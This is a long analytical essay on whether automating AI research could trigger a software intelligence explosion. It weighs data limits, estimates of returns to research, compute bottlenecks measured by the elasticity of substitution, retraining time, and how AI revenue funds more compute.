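Data written by human experts is limited instead by budgets and the number of available experts, because companies pay doctors, scientists and programmers to write questions and worked answers. Better AI does not automatically produce more of it. Millidge compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which specialists spelled out their knowledge by hand, and has become slightly more inclined to expect advanced AI to arrive later. If models need this much tailored material, they may still lack a general ability to learn.

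AI-generated data could create a feedback loop, since a better model may produce better training data for its successor. Data selection might also be easy to automate. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error, training models on different selections and comparing them. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho suggests that AI might even drive an explosion in AI capability by building better practice environments for reinforcement learning, work that may depend less on ever-larger training runs.

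R-Zero got worse after a few rounds of learning from its own answers, which shows how such a loop can fail when nothing reliable checks the data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of worked examples from every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but would not stop it from accelerating.

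## Whether better AI outpaces the rising difficulty of research

When AI does the research, better algorithms have two opposite effects on the next round of progress. They let the same chips run more AI researchers, which speeds up the search for improvements. But the easiest improvements have already been found, so the remaining ones take more work to find.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. At first the chips can run only one researcher, and doubling efficiency takes two papers, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency would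 reach infinity eight months after the start if the pattern continued. Each doubling takes more papers than the last in both cases, but progress accelerates only if it takes less than twice as many, because the number of researchers has doubled.

### Deriving the threshold

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model of this process in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Applied to AI, the model is dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β), where A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ reflects how much parallel research is duplicated. If it is 0.6, doubling the labour makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. *Idea difficulty*, β, determines how quickly improvements get harder to find.

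Suppose the labour is human and fixed. Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of δL^λA^(−β), which falls as A rises. If β is 0.5, the growth rate halves every time A quadruples. Efficiency keeps improving, but more slowly than exponentially. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recounts Jones's suggestion that technology had nevertheless grown exponentially because it allowed the population to grow.

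AI could supply researchers much faster. If AI does all the research, then L = C × A, where C is the compute for running AI researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. At 500,000 tokens for a day's research, that would match the work of about 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needed no more compute to run than today's models.

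Replacing L with C × A gives dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β). With C fixed, this is the earlier growth equation with growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates by itself if p is above 1, or equivalently if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research*, r, so the threshold is r = 1.

For example, suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and algorithms improve by 1 percent. With no extra labour, the speed of progress, dA/dt, would rise by 1 − β percent, or 0.5 percent. The extra AI researchers add another 0.6 percent, for a total of 1.1 percent, slightly more than the 1 percent needed for acceleration.

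The step from A to L works only if A measures how efficiently a model runs, but most data on algorithmic efficiency are about training. Better training methods make AI researchers more capable rather than more numerous. Chan and colleagues get the same equation for this case by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call a potentially questionable assumption.

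### Fast and slow loops

Passing the threshold does not by itself make growth fast. The table shows three loops in which the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and λ is 0.6.

| | r = 1.2 (β = 0.5) | r = 1 (β = 0.6) | r = 0.8 (β = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling | 0.933 times the one before | always the same | 1.11 times the one before |
| Gain after 2 years | 4.2-fold | 4-fold | 3.7-fold |
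| Gain after 5 years | 59-fold | 32-fold | 18-fold |
| Gain after 10 years | about 65,000-fold | 1,024-fold | about 140-fold |

With r at 1.2, efficiency would reach infinity after about 15 years, but its growth rate would take seven and a half years to double. After two years, someone measuring progress could hardly tell this loop from the one that is slowing down.

How quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, not on their ratio, r. Chan and colleagues use averages from three areas of AI research, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast in about 17 months. Lowering λ to 0.6 and β to 0.43 leaves r about the same but shrinks the difference, so the tenfold speed-up takes about three years.

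A λ of 1.40 also seems too high. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas the duplication penalty is meant to reflect researchers repeating each other's work. The 17-month figure therefore depends on a value that many economists would rule out.

Progress can also be fast below the threshold. Eth and Davidson consider an AI workforce large enough to double efficiency in the first month after full automation. With r at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but efficiency still improves about 30-fold in under a year. With r at 3, the same four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

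### Harder ideas in other fields

The best-known evidence that research is getting harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of chip density every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Agriculture and drug development also needed ever more research to keep progressing at the same rate.

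This is good evidence that β is above zero, but r can still be above 1. When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Chip density doubled about 20 times over those four decades, while research effort doubled only about four times, so r was roughly 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips, though they think these may be somewhat high. Chip progress did not become explosive, because people did most of the research and better chips did not produce more people.

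The same distinction explains an apparent conflict in the literature. Cunningham and colleagues cite Bloom's work as showing that the feedback from existing technology to new technology is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. This feedback is 1 − β, which leaves out any extra research labour that better technology supplies, whereas the argument for an AI feedback loop depends on including that labour.

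The returns look much worse for the American economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues' central estimate of r is about 0.32, assuming λ is 1. If AI research had returns that low, each doubling of efficiency would take more than four times as long as the one before, and progress from the loop would soon slow to almost nothing.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed those data and got a similar value, about 0.25, but they doubt it means much. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent. The two series rose together so closely that, for separating λ from β, the 67 years of data are only about as informative as three independent observations. The data could not even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. That seems very unlikely, but ruling it out requires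 other evidence.

### Estimates for software

Software is closer to AI research than the whole economy is, but λ and β are also hard to estimate separately for software. If research effort and efficiency both double every year, for example, setting both λ and β to 0.5 fits the data exactly as well as setting both to 1. Researchers can estimate the ratio r from steady growth, but to estimate λ and β separately they need periods when effort and efficiency did not move together.

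The chess program Stockfish provides such data. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared network, so Erdil and colleagues could measure research effort by the number of tests a day. To measure efficiency, they converted improvements in playing strength into the increase in computing speed that would have had the same effect. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives an r of 0.83.

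Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55 percent a year) by that of testing (23 percent) would have given an r of 2.4 instead of 0.83. This shortcut works best when growth rates are steady. The gap is worrying because most other estimates of r come from much less data. Even for Stockfish, progress might partly increase the number of tests, since volunteers may contribute more when a project is going well.

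Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement for each of four other areas of software. They combined each rate with the number of people publishing papers in that area and broad initial assumptions about λ and β. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) later applied a similar method to language models.

| Area | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
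|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming (planning under constraints) | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (checking logical conditions) | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

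In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calculated the chess range as a 95 percent interval from the published standard error. The other ranges are 90 percent intervals.

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the estimate for chess, which has the best data, is below 1. The language-model estimate is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement, and its whole range is above 1. That range covers only uncertainty within the estimation model, not errors in the measure of research effort.

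Counting only papers about language models leaves out relevant ideas from other fields. The transformer, for example, uses "residual connections", a technique inspired by work on computer vision. If research in these neighbouring fields grew more slowly than research on language models, total effort also grew more slowly than the paper count, and r is higher than the estimate. Including every computer vision paper, however, would count many that contributed nothing to language models.

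A company's staff numbers are another possible measure. According to Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, or about 1.2 doublings a year. If algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, or about 1.6 doublings, r would be 1.3. It would be 2.7 with Anson Ho's more recent guess of tenfold, but only 0.5 with the 1.5-fold progress that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models. So r could be on either side of the threshold, depending on which estimate of past algorithmic progress is right.

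These calculations count only people. When Ho and Whitfill also counted research compute, which had grown faster than staff, their figures gave an r of just under 1.

Tadepalli tried to measure the efficiency of running models, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run. His main evidence was the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Because this evidence covered only a few models over a short period, he combined it with three estimates based on training. The resulting r was 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, so even this more suitable measure leaves it uncertain whether better AI outpaces the rising difficulty of research.

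### From "above 1" to "1 to 4", and back down

Eth and Davidson started with Erdil and colleagues' estimates, giving most weight to computer vision. They added a rough estimate for algorithms in general. A typical class of algorithms had become about 28 percent more efficient each year, while programming employment and the number of computer science graduates had grown by around 7 percent a year. That suggests an r of about 4, although Eth and Davidson advise treating this figure with particular caution.

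Eth and Davidson then made two upward adjustments to r. The estimates mostly measure training efficiency, so they leave out gains from post-training, better code around the model and methods that let a model work faster. Eth and Davidson thought including these might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities could plausibly double it again, since a model that can do new kinds of research is worth more than a copy of the old one that needs less compute. Their best guess was that r is about 1 to 4.

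These factors of two are judgements, and without them the central estimate for computer vision is 1.4. Eth and Davidson also lowered their guess to roughly 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware, because the historical data come from years when fast-growing compute may have been helping researchers find better algorithms. This lower range is the relevant one, since the question is whether the loop can sustain itself on fixed hardware, and the threshold is well inside it.

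The size of the adjustment for capabilities depends on whether many weaker researchers can replace a better one. The Jones model assumes they can. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If they can't, more capable models could raise r well above the estimates based on efficiency, but making existing models cheaper to run would contribute less than the Jones model assumes. Ho and Whitfill add that if researchers measured progress by intelligence instead of efficiency, the measured growth might be much slower, which would lower r.

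### How long the returns have to last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that proponents of explosive self-improvement assume high returns over a long series of improvements without justifying that assumption. New ideas are becoming harder to find in fields such as chip design, and Thorstad sees this as a reason to expect returns to shrink.

Supporters of the feedback loop agree that r must eventually fall. It would be zero at the limit of what fixed hardware can do, because further research would not help. They argue that an acceleration requires r to be above 1 only for a limited period. Ord argues that an equation predicting infinite growth can still be a good model of part of the curve. Cunningham and colleagues think even a temporary self-sustaining acceleration would be notable.

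This reply is weaker the longer the stretch has to be. In the Jones model, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so for it to rise tenfold, A must grow by a factor of 10^(1/(λ−β)). With Chan and colleagues' values, A must grow about 370-fold. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, A must grow ten billion-fold, and r would have to stay at 1.2 throughout. Thorstad's objection is therefore much stronger against a loop that barely passes the threshold.

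Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that, after full automation, efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching effective limits. If r stayed at 1.2 and λ at 0.6, progress would be about 4 times as fast after 6 factors of ten and about 40 times as fast after 16. With Chan and colleagues' values, it would be over 200 times as fast after only 6.

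Eth and Davidson give two reasons to expect a lot of room for improvement. Humans were the first species on Earth able to do science, and there is no reason to think they are also the most intelligent species possible. The first AI systems to match human researchers will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses by adulthood, so their training could become much more efficient.

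These are reasonable arguments that the limits are far away, but r could fall below 1 long before AI reaches them. Past values of r come from human researchers improving much weaker systems, and some of the easiest gains will be gone by the time AI can do all the research. Eth and Davidson think an explosion is more likely if full automation comes soon, because r will have had less time to fall.

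## How fixed computing power limits the loop

Returns to research above 1 are enough for acceleration only if research needs nothing but researchers. AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose one thinks a new optimiser would cut the cost of training by 5 percent. Theory rarely predicts such small effects, so the researcher has to train one model with the new optimiser and another with the old one. If better algorithms let a company run a thousand times as many researchers on the same chips, they will have far more ideas but no more chips to test them on.

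AI companies already spend most of their research compute budgets on work other than training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of it. The other 90 percent went to experiments and related work, including generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released. Final runs accounted for 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. These figures measure spending, and chips often sit idle between experiments, so experiments probably made up a smaller share of the calculations than of the cost.

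Companies evidently value experiments highly. The spending figures don't show whether more researchers, or better ones, could manage with fewer.

### Complements and substitutes

A *production function* is an equation for how much output a mix of inputs yields. The one usually used for this question has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If compute (K) and research labour (L) have equal weights, research output is Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

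Suppose compute stays at 1 while labour rises from 1 to 100. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of compute times labour, so output is 10. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and output is (0.5 + 5)^2, or about 30.

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 100,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
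| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | none |
| 2 | 30 | about 25,000 | none |

When σ is below 1, compute and labour are *complements*, and adding labour cannot raise output above the ceiling. They are *substitutes* when σ is above 1, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

Once research output reaches a ceiling, algorithmic efficiency keeps improving but follows a power law, as it does in the Jones model with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and colleagues also get a power law for fixed compute by assuming that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. They chose this assumption because it is plausible and simplifies their forecasts, but it rules out a software intelligence explosion.

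At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but fixed compute still weakens the loop because only one of the two inputs grows. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two-thirds, based on its share of research spending at leading companies. That leaves one-third for labour, so r has to be above 3, rather than 1, for progress to accelerate. Their central estimate of r for language models was only 1.89.

However, better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can test twice as many such models. The number of experiments then doubles along with the number of researchers, and the threshold for r goes back to 1. This works only if researchers can keep learning from models of a fixed ability. If they have to experiment on models close to the best available, each experiment needs more compute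 as the best models grow, and better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments.

### Two opposite estimates

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They think a software intelligence explosion is plausible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, which they think is fairly unlikely.

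The data consist of 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. In the model, a 1 percent rise in relative wages increases compute per employee by σ percent, so the data on wages, prices and staff give an estimate of σ.

Whitfill and Wu first measured research compute in arithmetic operations and estimated σ at 2.58. They then measured it in near-frontier experiments, dividing research compute by the compute that the company used to train its models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

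Both results reflect compute's growing share of research budgets. Arithmetic operations have become much cheaper relative to wages, so companies seem to be replacing labour with compute. But near-frontier experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, because frontier models have grown so much. When compute is measured in these experiments, companies seem to be paying more and more for something they can't do without.

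Whitfill and Wu also varied the data and methods:

| Data or method | σ, counting operations | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Relative wages predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. With equal weights, it would limit research output to a little over 300 times its starting level. That ceiling is high, and the estimate is close enough to 1 that there may be no ceiling. Still, one change in how they calculated prices moved the estimate from strong substitutes to weak complements.

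The data on research compute are the weakest. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, although their method depends on companies adjusting that number. They acknowledge that the estimate based on these experiments could be badly wrong.

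The ratio also looks far too low. According to Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final training runs. An error of the same size every year would not affect σ, but one that grew or shrank would. Epoch AI notes that it is not known how OpenAI separates research compute from training compute in its accounts.

Whitfill and Wu do not say which estimate to believe. Counting operations lets them use better data, but they argue that if this were the right way to count, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed σ, and it changed σ a great deal. This argument seems weak, because research compute in their data is simply a third of training compute. Once the equation includes training compute, only the number of employees is left to explain, so σ would probably have changed anyway.

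They also consider the matter unsettled because they had data from only four companies, and the growth of training runs accounts for much of the variation in it. Productivity gains might also have raised both wages and the use of compute, which would look like substitution. The model treats all research labour as equal in skill and speed, as Whitfill confirmed in an online reply, so it cannot show whether cleverer researchers would need fewer experiments.

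### Ways around the limit

Before these estimates, sceptics had to use values of σ from other industries. Epoch AI had cited American manufacturing, where σ between labour and capital is about 0.7. With equal weights, that value would limit AI progress to about six times its current pace, however many researchers a company ran.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson objects that such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands or millions. Estimates over longer periods also tend to give a σ closer to 1, perhaps because businesses find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks automated researchers might do this in days or weeks, though they would presumably need experiments to find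 out which new ways were better.

Davidson also finds the implied ceiling hard to believe, because it means that even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make progress only six times as fast. He considers any ceiling below tenfold implausible and is doubtful about ceilings below thirtyfold, so he thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low ceiling.

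Davidson argues that the exact value of σ within that range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high. With equal weights, a 1,000-fold increase in labour raises output 32-fold at σ = 1 but only 10-fold at σ = 0.83.

#### Smaller and better experiments

Researchers could run more experiments on the same chips by making each experiment smaller. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But some algorithms help only at large scale, and the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure to what extent many small experiments could replace large ones.

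Shrinking experiments once won't keep progress accelerating. If researchers learn to work with models a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments, but the number of experiments then stops growing. For it to keep growing on a fixed number of chips, experiments have to keep shrinking relative to the best models.

AI systems doing research could also choose and run experiments better than people do. Eth and Davidson expect them to find bugs before a run starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and analyse every result in depth. Davidson cites a survey of eight human AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its typical one. This suggests large gains from better researchers, though the sample is very small. The gains may also run out, because further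 thought can't add much to an experiment that is already well designed.

Companies might rely more on improvements that need few large experiments, such as better prompts or better code around a model. Davidson argues that only one such route has to work. However, loops that leave the underlying model unchanged have so far tended to stop producing gains, so these improvements may not take progress very far.

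#### What history suggests

Davidson also argues that near-frontier experiments are not essential. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer of these experiments, yet by his account algorithmic progress has not slowed.

But the number of these experiments may not have fallen at the leading companies. A company that spends 100 times as much on its final training run can also spend 100 times as much on experiments. OpenAI's other research and development compute in 2024 would have been enough for about 900 experiments, each using 1 percent of the compute used for that year's final runs. A shortage at universities and small companies might have had little effect on the frontier.

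A broader historical argument compares how fast the two inputs have grown. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown perhaps a hundred-million-fold, and the labour working on leading models perhaps a few thousand-fold. If σ were 0.71 and the two inputs had started in balance, labour would now be so scarce that ten times as much compute would raise research output by only about 2 percent. Companies would then have little reason to buy more compute for research, but they want much more of it.

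This is strong evidence against a low σ if compute means arithmetic operations. It is much weaker if the input that matters is near-frontier experiments, because their number has not grown nearly as much. Companies would then have to keep buying compute just to run as many of these experiments as before. The price of operations has also fallen sharply relative to wages, so companies would have bought more compute per researcher even if the two were imperfect complements.

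Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. In such an explosion, effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Epoch AI considers the argument for a compute bottleneck suggestive but the evidence for it shaky. Both positions seem reasonable, because whether limited compute would prevent an explosion depends mainly on how much researchers can learn from ever smaller experiments, which nobody has measured at the leading companies.

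### The time a training run takes

Even if a company has plenty of compute for experiments, many improvements help the loop only after it has trained a new model. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days. If each generation of AI researchers took three months to train, there could be at most four generations a year, however quickly each one found improvements.

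Training runs could get shorter, though. Eth and Davidson give the example of a 30-fold gain in training efficiency after a two-month run. The developer could make the next run a third as long and still have ten times the effective compute. Developers would also have more reason to finish runs early when progress was fast, because a model that took months to train would soon be out of date.

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson's central guess is that efficiency has to double about five times for the pace of software progress to double. If models also have to be retrained from scratch, a sixth doubling can be used to halve the training time, so the whole cycle takes half as long after six doublings instead of five. In a more extreme case, where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the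 number to two, so it slows the fastest explosions proportionally more.

This calculation assumes that companies gradually shorten their runs as progress speeds up. If AI took over all the research while runs were still long, the delay would be larger. Davidson simulated this with efficiency initially doubling every two to six weeks. The table shows how many months each simulation took to reach infinity.

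| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

If each training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long but doesn't prevent it. Improvements that need no retraining, such as ways to run a model with less computing power, could shorten the delay.

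The simulations have no minimum time for retraining. Eth and Davidson suggest that training runs could eventually take almost no time, but Ord doubts that generation times could shrink that far. A one-week minimum would prevent growth to infinity for improvements that need a new model. It would still allow about 50 generations a year, so progress could be extremely fast.

### Testing the limit directly

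Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data, and that experiments would now be more useful. They propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves algorithms.

With equal weights and balanced inputs, cutting a team's compute to a tenth would reduce its output to 18 percent of the previous level if σ is 0.5, 32 percent if σ is 1, and 43 percent if σ is 2. A real trial would need at least three budgets, because the weights are also unknown and a single comparison cannot separate their effect from that of σ. The trial would also have to last long enough for teams to adapt to their budgets, since Davidson expects substitution to become easier with time.

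Ho and Whitfill also want to know how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing LSTMs and transformers at different sizes, but their largest models were tiny by current standards. A third proposal, to measure how much software progress comes from data, has progressed further because Patel and Han have now run such an experiment, also with small models.

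Nobody appears to have published a trial that assigned compute budgets at random. Whitfill and Wu wrote in a 2025 paper that they planned randomised trials to measure σ. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still cited that paper when discussing whether experiment compute is a bottleneck. They asked AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models for research.

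Trials of this kind are hard to do well. METR (2026) says that even the effect of AI help on researchers' productivity is very difficult to measure accurately. Ho and Whitfill add that testing an algorithm at the scale of the leading models takes as much compute as training one, so very few organisations could do it.

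## The cost of taking part, and how AI revenue pays for more compute

Matching an existing model gets cheaper every year, even though training the best model in the world is getting more expensive. The expense of frontier-scale experiments therefore seems to count against premise 4, that entry is cheap enough for the loop to continue, only when the goal is to train the best model.

Chip performance per dollar improves 49 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given capability 3-fold a year, the cost of reaching that capability falls about 4.5-fold a year. With the faster estimate of 10-fold, it falls about 15-fold. The compute used to train frontier models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. The table applies these rates to a training run that costs $100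 million today.

| Years from now | Matching today's best model (algorithms improve 3-fold a year) | Matching today's best model (10-fold a year) | Matching the best model of that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $22 million | $6.7 million | $350 million |
| 2 | $5 million | $450,000 | $1.2 billion |
| 3 | $1.1 million | $30,000 | $4.3 billion |

Even with the slower estimate, staying at the frontier for three years costs almost 4,000 times as much as matching today's best model.

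These figures cover only final training runs, not the experiments that take up most of a leading company's research compute. A newcomer that copies published methods can skip many of those experiments, but a company that wants to lead has to pay for them. It also needs chips to serve its customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

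### How far behind the cheaper models are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how much a smaller budget can achieve. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train and Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, about an eleventh as many. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives a rental price of around $2 an hour for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. At that price, if the chips ran at 40 percent of peak speed, training would cost roughly $90 million for GPT-5 and $8 million for Kimi K2.5.

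Algorithmic progress of 3- to 10-fold a year would have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.7 to 3 between the two releases. Some of the remaining gap may be error, since Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. Distillation could also explain part of it, since the compute used to train the teacher model isn't counted. Kimi K2.5 may also be less capable than its score suggests.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 4 months on the ECI, or 8 points. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, 8 points is about 7 months of progress, so 4 months may be too low. Other measures also suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities and about 7 months for working out how furniture fits together. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis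 finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of 4 to 7 months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, possibly because developers of open models tune them more closely to well-known tests.

A lag of a few months would matter much more if progress sped up. With compute growing 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold, so a developer four months behind has about 40 percent as much as the leader. If progress became three times as fast, the same lag would leave it with only 7 percent. Followers that rely on distillation also need access to the leaders' models, so they could not distil a company's best model if the company kept it for its own research.

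### A few builders and many contributors

A broad network of contributors is weakest at training large models. At the end of 2025, the largest models used a thousand times as much compute as the largest training runs over the internet. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that gap would put a developer with equally good methods about two and a half years behind the frontier.

Improving the software around a model costs far less than training a new one. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run cost $22,000. The price of using a model at a given level of performance also fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI, and models that fit on a consumer graphics chip match the best models from a year or less earlier. Thousands of groups could therefore take part in this kind of self-improvement. But the gains tend to stall until someone trains a better underlying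 model, and only a few companies can train the best ones.

Those companies do not yet have most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models and other uses, such as recommending videos and adverts.

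OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's AI compute may rise quickly. If they had 20 percent now, and their compute grew 4-fold a year while the world total grew 3-fold, they would have about 80 percent within five years.

### Better AI pays for more chips

The leading companies can expand this fast partly because customers pay for better AI. The companies spend that revenue on chips and data, which make the next models better and bring in more revenue. This loop is slower than the software loop because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

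Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. At first, investors covered much of these companies' costs. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's optimistic projection in December 2025 was a loss of $5.2 billion for the year on revenue of $4.5 billion, so investors were paying more than half of its operating costs. By May 2026, its revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $47 billion. Its compute spending in the third quarter ran at almost $40 billion a year, so revenue could now cover it.

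Davidson and colleagues study how this economic loop combines with the technological one, in which AI speeds up research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. To state this exactly, list everything that accumulates, such as algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Then make a table, M, showing by what percentage the speed of growth of each item rises when any item increases by 1 percent. As Cunningham and colleagues present the result, growth accelerates by itself if

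ρ(M) > 1,

where ρ(M) is the table's largest eigenvalue, the same kind of measure that Burtsev uses for networks of research groups.

Two loops can pass this threshold together even if neither could alone. Suppose that 1 percent more effective compute makes algorithms improve 0.55 percent faster and, by raising revenue, makes the stock of chips grow 0.55 percent faster. If only algorithms or only chips can grow, the growth exponent is 0.55 and progress slows. But if both increase by 1 percent, effective compute increases by 2 percent and both then grow 1.1 percent faster, which is enough for growth to accelerate.

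If algorithms and chips each start out growing at 50 percent a year, either one alone would be 14 times its starting level after ten years. If they grow together, each would be about 1,000 times its starting level after ten years and would reach infinity after 20.

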